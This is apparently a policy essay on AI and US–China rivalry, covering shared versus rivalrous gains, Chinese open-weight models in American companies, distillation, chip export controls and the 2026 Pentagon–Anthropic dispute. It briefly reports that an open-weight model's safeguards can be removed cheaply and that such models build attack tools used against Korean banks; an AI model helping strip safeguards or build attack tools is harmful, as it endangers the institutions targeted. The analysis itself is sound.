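### Five kinds of gain

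Ding and Dafoe's formula for strategic assets includes a score for how far an asset's side effects favour one nation. We can also ask how far the gains themselves favour one nation.

| Gain from AI | Who receives it | How far it comes at a rival's expense |
|---|---|---|
| Published science and medicine | Anyone who can use the results | Very little, unless the results have military uses |
| Cheaper goods and services through trade | Buyers and sellers in both countries | Little, while buyers can find another seller |
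| Market rents (profits above the competitive level) | Companies that win the customers | Largely, though customers benefit when rents fall |
| Control of supply | The country that can cut others off | Almost entirely, until the others find a substitute |
| Military lead | The country that is ahead | Almost entirely |

China and the United States both contribute heavily to published science. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites an estimate that China produced more than 35% of the papers in top journals in 2022, more than the United States or the European Union. About 37% of the world's leading AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. American scientists would now lose a great deal if the two countries kept their results secret.

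A shared gain may still be very unequal. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* reports that income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about one twenty-fifth today, although the main inventions of the Industrial Revolution have been public knowledge for generations. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will separate countries in the same way, and promises that America will win the race. Mali's history also fits Powell's model, since France conquered what is now Mali in the late nineteenth century, when industrial weapons had made such conquests easy.

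A military lead is valuable because rivals lack it. If two armies improve equally, neither country is safer and both have paid for the improvement. Some defensive gains, however, are shared. If AI helps both countries repair the software their hospitals use, both benefit at the expense of criminals.

### Chinese models in American companies

American companies' use of Chinese AI shows how rivals can share commercial gains. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used in the American economy, which they attributed to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. In an April letter to Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, the House Homeland Security Committee noted that he had publicly called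 the model "fast and cheap". DoorDash uses several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites two figures from the report. In August, 60% of American token requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could also cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers want to choose between models, so they may be more sensitive to price than most buyers. Its records also exclude companies that run open models on their own computers. Overall adoption of open-weight models could therefore be higher or lower than 60%.

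When an American company switches from an American AI lab to a cheaper Chinese service, part of what it saves is profit the lab loses. Suppose the company pays the lab $30 million a year and the Chinese service charges $1 million. The company saves $29 million a year by switching. If the lab was spending $10 million to serve it, the lab loses $20 million in profit, and the United States as a whole is $9 million better off. If the company instead runs the Chinese model on its own computers, it may pay nobody in China.

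An American company that builds with a Chinese model can also capture much of the value. SpaceX bought Cursor in August at a valuation of $60 billion, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor's customers and engineers presumably account for most of that value, but the company built its product partly with a Chinese model.

American labs are the clearest losers. Uren thinks the greatest danger is that they will be unable to compete with models that are good enough and far cheaper. The labs' income helps fund the next generation of models, so the same imports that make American businesses richer could slow American progress at the frontier. The lost income matters for security only if it reduces research that contributes to military strength. Cheap models also push labs to become more efficient, and customers who need the best system will still pay for it.

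### Distillation

Rivals can gain from each other's AI without a deal. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and gains some of its abilities without repeating all the research. The House committees say federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. A White House memo had already described deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*.

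Grieco's formula shows why governments object so strongly. Suppose a lab makes $1 million from accounts it believes belong to ordinary customers, and the answers save a Chinese developer $20 million in research. Then U is 1 − 19k, where k is the weight the government gives to the gap in gains. U is negative once k exceeds about 0.05, so even a government that cared very little about the gap would want to stop the sale.

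The lab would also want to stop it, because the lab is helping to train a competitor. But some American companies have less reason to refuse to help Chinese developers. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes the committees' concern about American data-labelling firms that supply them with training data. A firm that sells labelled data but no models of its own loses little when its customer's model improves, so its commercial interest differs from the national interest as its government sees it.

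The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models. The size of that contribution is hard to establish, because ideas also spread in ways that blocking every fraudulent account would not prevent. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), OpenAI made systems like its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 with a graph of its performance, and DeepSeek made R1 by copying and improving on American training techniques.

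Some of the gains from distillation return to the United States. American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and the American company Anysphere built a product on Moonshot's model. If the accusation is correct, Anysphere obtained, at a low price, abilities that an American lab had paid to develop. In that case, the labs lost income, but users in both countries benefited.

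Hacking abilities spread in the same way. The committees report that in September an American lab judged Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable at building complete attack tools to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Attackers could use such tools against Chinese institutions too, so China shares the danger.

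### Control of supply

The House committees fear that cheap Chinese models will become expensive to replace. Their main precedent is telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

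There is some evidence that China wants this kind of dependence. The committees say its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also cite Chinese state researchers who wrote of exporting technology cheaply and making users depend on China by tying them closely to the products around it. State funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the strategy as giving away the weights, selling the technology around them and owning the resulting dependency.

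The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it if the developer leaves the market, though it would gradually fall behind as newer models appeared elsewhere. The committees think replacing a model can take months, whereas removing Huawei's equipment takes years. Cursor has told them it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, which suggests it expects to find substitutes. A company that relies on a Chinese cloud service is more vulnerable, because the provider can cut it off immediately. So is a company that does not know which model it uses, which can happen because developers can rename an open model and build it into other products.

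The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways ordinary tests miss. Uren finds this vague, because any AI system might have hidden faults. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted and checks model files before using them. In Smalley (2026), *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery predicts that companies will ignore security to save money. DoorDash's answer is some evidence against that, but a company under congressional investigation has good reason to describe itself as careful.

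### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Economic growth would be much more threatening if it let one country leave all the others behind. Forethought explores this possibility in an essay, though it calls its conclusions tentative. To pull ahead, the leading country would not need to attack anyone or break any international rule.

When two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, the larger one always remains the same number of times larger. AI that could do all mental and physical work might change this. A country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought represents this with the equation

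Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − cY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and c is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and grows by 3% a year, while the other starts with 40% and grows by 2%, and they neither trade nor copy each other. The first bloc would have 86% of world output after 30 years and 98% after 33. Soon after that the equation gives infinite output, so it can only illustrate how a lead might grow for a while.

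Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, but presents this as a limitation of its economic analysis.

Even with explosive growth, the argument depends on several further assumptions:

- **The leader must have more than half of world output.** Countries that trade freely grow together, so the rest of the world could otherwise combine and outgrow the leader. The United States has about 25%. Forethought thinks AI could raise that to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution, and notes that the United States and its allies already have more than half between them.
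- **It must accept losses at first.** No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that produce them. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. That might seem a small price if output later doubled every year.
- **It must stop others from copying its technology.** Countries that are behind can often adopt inventions more cheaply than the leader can make them.
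- **A winning bloc must stay together.** If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 might later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

Forethought is least certain that a leader could prevent copying. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn most by selling advice to foreign businesses. A German factory might use an American system's advice to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. If Washington banned such sales, American companies would lose income and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

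A participant in a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks will become rare once AI systems do the research, because no human employee will know the secrets and no human spy can join the team. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This reply addresses spying better than it addresses sales, since companies would still want foreign customers, and a rival could buy a robot and take it apart. The argument also assumes that rivals would not attack or impose such an embargo, but nuclear-armed rivals might.

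The open-weight models of 2026 support Forethought's doubts. American companies sell their models' answers worldwide, Chinese developers learn from those answers, and anyone can download the resulting models. People still direct most research, so this pattern may not hold once research is fully automated. For now, a country would probably need an enormous government effort to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks such an effort would most likely come from a group of democracies that extends its controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian states behind, though a small group that seized power in one country might also attempt it. The danger therefore comes more from governments that restrict commerce to keep their rivals poor than from ordinary commerce.

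A country might also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system's resources, which far exceed the Earth's. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy, for example, reaches the Earth. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

Suppose the leader gained 1,000 from AI and another country gained 10. By Grieco's formula, the second country would refuse the arrangement once k exceeded about 0.01. But Lieshout's objection applies here too. If the leader could grow without this trade, the second country would give up its own 10 and barely slow the leader.

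### When shared gains become rivalrous

Whether gains from AI are shared or come at a rival's expense depends most on how hard it is to use force against that rival. As long as both great powers can retaliate with nuclear weapons, neither can easily use extra wealth from AI to conquer the other. If AI made a disarming attack possible, much of the economic growth that could fund one would become threatening, including growth in chips and power stations that also serve hospitals. This is a reason to watch the security of nuclear forces more closely than a rival's growth rate.

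Trade also becomes rivalrous when a seller can withhold something the buyer cannot replace. For many countries, this is already true of advanced chips. It is mostly not true of downloaded models, but it could become more so if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best work after American companies had come to rely on it. A company can reduce the risk by keeping a tested replacement.

Small gaps matter more if they grow by themselves and others cannot copy the leader. A ban on selling ordinary AI products to a country that could not realistically use them for war would be a warning sign, because it would suggest the aim was to widen the economic gap.

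Countries also worry more about the gap when two of them matter far more than the rest. If several other countries could build good models and supply chips, a country that refused to trade with its rival would lose more and hurt the rival less. Governments can influence how many alternative suppliers there are. Both Uren and the House committees want a competitive American open-weight model, which would give companies in many countries an alternative to Chinese suppliers while keeping the benefits of cheap AI.

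## How an economic or a security framing changes industrial policy

The 2025 critic who preferred an economic view of superintelligence argued in part that industrial policy would have had better results if it had been framed around AI's economic value. This is true only if the way officials describe AI changes what they do, and if the economic description leads to better policies than the security one.

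The effect of a framing on industrial policy is hard to isolate, because people often choose the framing that suits a policy they already want. A chipmaker that hopes to sell to China will say exports strengthen American leadership, while its opponents will say they strengthen the Chinese army. If interests decide the policy and the framing comes afterwards, a different framing would have changed little.

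### How a description could change a policy

A security framing changes industrial policy most directly through the law. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, but they can skip these steps for export controls. For example, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, let some advanced AI chips go to China and took effect the day it was published in January. Because the law did not require public comment, it also did not require an analysis of the effects on small businesses, and the bureau prepared none. The bureau classed the rule's main benefit as national security, which exempted it from a presidential order that makes agencies cut old rules when they add new ones. The bureau did estimate the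 paperwork, and expected 100 more licence applications a year, which would take about 28 hours to fill in.

A security framing can affect whether anyone has to weigh a policy's costs in public. It may also put a defence ministry in the lead instead of a commerce ministry, so that the officials in charge hear from generals and intelligence officers rather than mostly from exporters.

Framing can also change who supports a policy. Promises of jobs attract companies, unions and regional politicians, whereas a foreign threat can unite legislators who agree on little else. Framing may also change how a rival responds. China might treat an American subsidy for data centres as ordinary competition if Washington presents it as a way to raise growth, but as a hostile act if Washington presents it as a way to defeat China. This effect is probably weaker for export bans, which hurt Chinese companies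 however Washington describes them.

### The rivalry with Japan

In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan would overtake the United States in technology. Japan was a military ally, so economic and security worries were mixed. The government, academics and industry associations published dozens of lists of critical technologies. Enough time has passed to judge the resulting decisions, and Ding and Dafoe checked some of them against their formula for strategic assets.

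One of the clearest mistakes came from economic statistics. In 1986 the Commerce Department reported that the United States had a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-tech industries. The report caused alarm that did not depend on any claim about national security, and new councils, commissions and institutes followed. But the department had counted whole industries rather than only high-tech products, so its category for office and computing machines included scales and cash registers. For 1985 to 1988, counting by industry gave a deficit of $17 billion, whereas counting only high-tech products gave a surplus of $3.5 billion.

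Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, are a better example for the critic. In 1986 the US government declared the whole industry strategic and negotiated with Japan and other countries to limit their exports to the United States for five years. Many of the tools were standard models that several countries could supply. New producers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were already making the United States less dependent on Japan, and the limits held them back. Ding and Dafoe think the government should have concentrated on a few specialised products, such as grinders for ceramics, in which Japan dominated American imports.

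They also argue that security concerns, rather than lobbying, were the main reason for the limits. The industry consisted of many small firms, which made it hard to organise, and its workers could easily find other jobs. If they are right, a security framing caused a clumsy policy. But the industry's trade association had asked for protection in 1983, under a law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Such a law encourages companies to describe their problems as security problems, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the framing from that of the companies' interests.

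Security officials also missed real dangers. In November 1988 Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre that the United States needed for missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing because of foreign competition. Testing and approving a replacement fibre would have taken longer than the existing supply would last. The government and the aerospace industry eventually negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open. The Pentagon's lists had ranked technologies by their importance to future weapons, so officials overlooked an ordinary material with a single supplier.

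The Pentagon's handling of software also supports the critic. By the mid-1980s its weapons systems used about 400 programming languages and variants. The Pentagon promoted its own standard language, Ada, but this made it harder to use commercial software, which was improving much faster. One Pentagon executive later admitted that adopting any existing language would have done more to reduce costs and improve quality. A more commercial outlook might have avoided this mistake, but it might not have overcome the rivalry between the armed services. The Air Force sent nobody to a conference on common standards, which kept one of its most complex aircraft projects out of the effort.

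Officials sometimes distinguished better between industries. They protected supercomputers more actively than steel because experience with one generation of supercomputers helped a company build the next, while steelmaking had become a standard technology that spread easily. The economist Laura Tyson, who later chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, wanted the government to support industries that benefited others and were hard for newcomers to enter. Her argument was economic, but a careful security argument would justify supporting many of the same industries.

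The case is more useful as a record of errors than as proof of cause and effect, which Ding and Dafoe do not claim it provides. A later review found that the lists of critical technologies had little formal influence on federal policy, and Japan's economic troubles removed the long-term danger in machine tools regardless of US policy. Officials using either framing wrongly treated everything in a broad category as equally important. An economic framing of AI could easily lead to the same error, for example by subsidising every company with "AI" in its name.

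### Allowing chip sales to China

American policy on AI chips changed direction several times between January 2025 and December 2026. The Biden administration had restricted exports of the best chips to China since October 2022. In its last days it proposed limits on worldwide sales, which the Trump administration later withdrew. Mint's *AI chip curbs trigger rare public fight* describes the unusual coalitions over the plan. A Republican-led House committee urged a Democratic president to go ahead, while an Oracle executive called the plan "extreme regulatory overreach". Companies responded to the security argument by saying that the controls risked hobbling American leadership, not that profits mattered more.

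In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips, to approved customers in China. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), Trump said that 25% would go to the US government. By taking a share of the sales, the government appears to be treating chips as merchandise. Yet in the January rule that carried out the decision, it presented the decision as a way to secure the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI.

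Under the rule, the government reviewed licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Sellers had to show that American customers would not wait longer for chips, and that shipments to China would not exceed half of what they had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who used them remotely. Two administrations thus cited national security to justify opposite policies on similar products.

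Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted H200 sales to China, so the government's 25% share has probably brought in little money.

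In July the administration also let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The announcement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure, but did not make clear which mattered more.

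### The market-share argument

Supporters of chip sales argue that export controls help China in the long run, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can use the income to improve its chips and compete abroad. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the controls. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former member of Congress points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

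The figure shows Huawei's growth, but not how much of it the American controls caused. China would probably want its own chip industry even without the controls, since the United States could impose them later. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all 880,000 approved chips, they would have shipped more chips to China than Huawei did in those six months. That would have taken business from Huawei, but also given Chinese laboratories a great deal of computing power. The case for the sales is stronger if dependence on American chips would last for many years than if the next few years of AI development are decisive.

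The former congressman supports the argument with the example of commercial communications satellites. In 1998 Congress reclassified them as munitions after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. The satellites then fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also govern exports of missiles and fighter jets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts. The former congressman voted for the law and now thinks it damaged the industry it was meant to protect.

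The satellite case is a more useful test than most because the satellites stayed the same while their legal category changed. But demand for satellites fell after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, which makes the damage from the law hard to measure. Congress later let the president reverse the change, and in 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list. The episode suggests that security law can push a commercial product's customers towards foreign suppliers, especially when foreign companies can already make something similar, though far fewer companies can make an equivalent to Nvidia's best chips.

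### Which department decides

Individual departments have not held consistent views on China, which suggests that a security framing does not work mainly by putting security officials in charge. In January 2020 the Commerce Department proposed tightening restrictions on Huawei by controlling foreign-made goods sold to the company once 10% of their value was American, instead of 25%. According to Reuters' *New U.S. curb on Huawei in limbo amid pushback from Pentagon*, the Commerce Department withdrew the rule after the Pentagon objected that it would harm American businesses. The Treasury also resisted it.

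By 2026 several US departments had changed their positions on restricting chip exports. They disagreed about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that officials suspected of helping China obtain restricted Nvidia chips. In Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Treasury, State and Defense had wanted to restrict Megaspeed for months. He blames the delay on Commerce, which he says "has the pen".

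Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* relays an Axios report that Trump had approved action three times that year against suspected chip diversion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly resisted and warned of a trade war. The report also claimed that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, which the Commerce Department denied. The department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies on 23 November.

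Control of the procedure mattered because one department could delay a measure that several others supported. But a department's usual focus on trade or defence is a poor guide to the arguments its leaders will use. Personal relationships, lobbying and the president's current negotiations with China may all matter more.

### The rule on remote computing

On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule to close a gap in the controls. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. Commerce took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed Commerce to issue it, which made clear that they had won the argument.

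WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly the computing power of 760 H200 chips. A data centre that already exceeds this limit must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient belongs to an American company.

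The rule is good evidence that a security framing can expand the government's legal powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that renting out computing power was not an export. It had supported a bill that would have given it authority over such services, but the bill did not become law. The law firm WilmerHale therefore doubts that the bureau has the authority for every part of the rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 November as the expected starting date and 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments, so companies could comment only on a rule that already bound them.

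Commercial considerations still shaped the details. The rule exempts data centres that provide computing only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement. This spares a large and fairly harmless business. Officials can evidently weigh economic costs under a security framing, though the law gives the public less opportunity to check how they did it.

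### The defence bill

Congress has been trying to take some of these decisions away from the executive. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would treat sales of advanced chips more like sales of weapons. Its chair, Brian Mast, said that he would have no business interfering with Nvidia's sales if the chips were only for video games, but that they concerned "the future of military warfare". David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, also used strategic terms to oppose the bill, endorsing a post that said it would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States favourably against China.

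Negotiators later considered adding the bill, now called the AI Overwatch Act, and two others to the annual defence bill. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had approved adding all three. Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them.
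- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and direct the administration to impose controls on foreign companies after a period of negotiation.

A legislature can use a security argument to take power back from a president as well as to hand it over, which complicates the usual worry that a security framing removes democratic checks. The AI Overwatch Act, for example, would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Comparing chips to weapons supports the case for this oversight because Congress already has a formal role in reviewing foreign arms sales.

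Comparing the two defence bills also gives a rough test of whether framing or interests decided the outcome. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks tried to add the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first access to advanced chips. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and it failed. Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. He made much the same argument about China in 2026, and this time the leaders of both parties agreed with him.

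Nvidia had become a much weaker opponent that year, while the danger from China had not obviously doubled. *The New York Times* reported in October that American intelligence suspected a former Megaspeed executive, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for China. Beijing denies it. Huang later accepted in closed testimony that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, but maintained that the company had obeyed the law. The Democrats had also won both chambers of Congress in November, which gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms before January.

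Companies also adjusted their arguments. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking requirements for chips untested and possibly infeasible. A few days before the final approval, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to install software that tracks where its processors are. Huang also told senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies, although he had called the Gain AI Act "detrimental" a year earlier.

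Interests and events therefore explain the timing of American chip policy better than framing does. Framing seems to have affected which arguments people could use in public. Nvidia, its critics and both administrations all had to say that their preferred policy would keep the United States ahead of China. A purely economic framing might have required officials to publish estimates of lost sales and higher prices, which would have been an improvement. It might also have led them to give too little weight to the American lead in computing power, one of the country's few large advantages. So the critic's claim is doubtful for chips, but more plausible for everyday AI applications, where there is less military advantage to lose.

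### Race rhetoric as an argument for deregulation

A security framing can also lead to less government control. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a common argument that governments must give up safety rules in order to win an AI race. Abiri, a law professor, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense as a security policy only under three assumptions:

- The lead that a country gains by deregulating will last.
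- Safety rules slow innovation substantially.
- Extra speed adds more to national security than the missing safeguards take away.

Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Abiri's evidence against the first is that the measured gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is good evidence that leads have been short, though a gap of a few months could matter more once AI automates its own research. Abiri's answer to the third is also fairly strong. A country that stops screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes a biological attack easier without gaining much.

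The case against the second assumption is weaker. Abiri says that well-designed rules often speed up innovation and credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD, but both companies also received generous government support. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment, and one review that Abiri cites found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. This suggests that sensible rules would do little harm to competitiveness, which is enough to undermine the argument for deregulation, but it gives little reason to think that rules would make AI companies faster.

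Abiri thinks the argument survives because it is useful to companies that want freedom from oversight and to politicians who like a simple story about a rival. Companies do make the argument. OpenAI told the government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. The companies may still believe the argument, even if it is also profitable for them.

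The race argument has not been enough to persuade Congress, but a president can act on it without Congress, at least in part. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States might otherwise lose to China, but the Senate blocked the moratorium in July. MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* describes a second attempt that December, when Trump and leading Republicans tried to override state AI laws through the defence bill and failed after resistance from both parties. Trump then promised an executive order, and wrote that there must be "only One Rulebook" if the country was to keep leading in AI.

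An economic framing can serve the same purpose. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. On 3 December 2026, Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, including data centres. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the White House presented the law both as a way to compete with China and as a source of jobs and cheaper electricity. The law gives opponents less time to challenge a project on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to stop construction.

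This ordinary law, which had support from both parties, weakened some of the same checks that security powers tend to weaken. But the legislature debated and voted on the trade-off, and it added a requirement that new data centres pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply. White House economists estimated that the law could add up to half a percentage point to annual growth. Anyone can compare that estimate with what happens, but it is harder to test a claim that a policy has kept the country ahead of China.

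### What governments say about their motives

*The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) records the industrial policy measures that governments in many countries introduced in 2023 and the reasons they gave. The most common reason was strategic competitiveness, but climate change, secure supply chains and national security were also important. Richer countries introduced most of the measures, and subsidies were the most common type.

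The study also found that governments were more likely to act in a sector after other governments had done so. This makes it less likely that an economic framing would have avoided a race in AI, because governments seem to match each other's subsidies even when they talk about competitiveness. However, this finding is only a correlation, and several governments may support the same sector because they all noticed the same opportunity or shortage.

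In *The Who, What, When, and How of Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to identify, from their descriptions, trade and investment policies whose stated aim was to change what a country produces. They found that industrial policy had grown more common since 2010, that rich countries used it most, and that it tended to favour industries in which the country was already competitive. This last finding fits the view that established companies influence policy, but governments may also have sensible reasons to back industries that have done well.

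Both datasets rely on the reasons governments give for their measures, and governments have an incentive to give whichever reasons voters and trading partners will accept. "Strategic competitiveness" is also ambiguous, because it can mean higher wages or a stronger position against China. Neither study tests the critic's claim directly. A direct test would take similar measures in the same industry that governments had justified differently, and compare prices, exports and productivity several years later.

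Experiments can separate the effect of a framing from the effect of people's interests, because researchers randomly assign the arguments people read. Zhang and Dafoe included one in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), a survey of 2,000 American adults. Some participants read a nationalist argument for military AI, some read about the risks of an arms race with China, some read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read no argument. All of them then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and how much they agreed that it should work with China to avoid an arms race.

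People on average weakly supported both cooperation and military investment, and many saw no conflict between them. Those who had read about the risks of an arms race favoured cooperation, while the other groups supported the two policies about equally. Framing had some effect, but the nationalist argument did not make people favour military investment over cooperation. The survey took place in 2018, when few people had used a capable AI system, and it measured opinions immediately after people read a short text. Officials who hear from lobbyists every week are probably harder to persuade.

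### China and the European Union

China's main public plan for AI, the "AI Plus" plan that the State Council published in August 2025, is largely economic. Its targets concern use more than invention. It aims for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach adoption rates above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. This is close to the policy implied by Ding's theory of diffusion, and a country can pursue most of it without taking anything from a rival.

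The economic language of China's plan has not reassured American officials. The House committees that investigated Chinese open-weight models saw the models' low prices as part of a strategy to make other countries dependent. China also runs a large military programme and wants to replace foreign chips, which gives American officials reason to look beyond the plan's wording. Chinese officials would probably be similarly suspicious of an American plan written entirely in terms of growth, particularly if American companies still had the strongest models.

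The European Union talks mainly about competitiveness. The European Commission's 2025 action plan for AI aims to make Europe a global leader, partly by building "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. When the Commission asked for expressions of interest, it received 76, which proposed 60 sites in 16 countries. An economic project like this gives many national governments a local reason to support it. The EU may also be tempted to spread the sites around for political reasons, when fewer sites in places with cheap electricity might be more useful.

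Security is part of the European plan too, since many Europeans worry about depending on American technology. But the EU has few ways to deny AI to a rival, apart from controls on Dutch chipmaking machines, so it has more reason to build than to restrict. China, which is behind in chips, has a similar reason to focus on wide use of the models it can run. The United States has the best chips and models and therefore the most to protect. Much of the difference between the three governments' language may reflect these positions.

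## What happened when the United States used security powers on AI models in 2026

In 2026, after more than three years of restricting exports of AI chips, American officials began using security powers on the models themselves. They used them twice, both times against Anthropic. The Pentagon excluded the company from defence work as a "supply chain risk", and the Commerce Department put export controls on its two most advanced models. These cases are better evidence of whether such powers suit AI than the predictions that preceded them, though two cases involving one company and one administration can't settle the question.

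### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for "all lawful uses". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the negotiations broke down. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, complaining that the armed forces depended on a provider who wanted to insert its "policy preferences in the middle of an operation".

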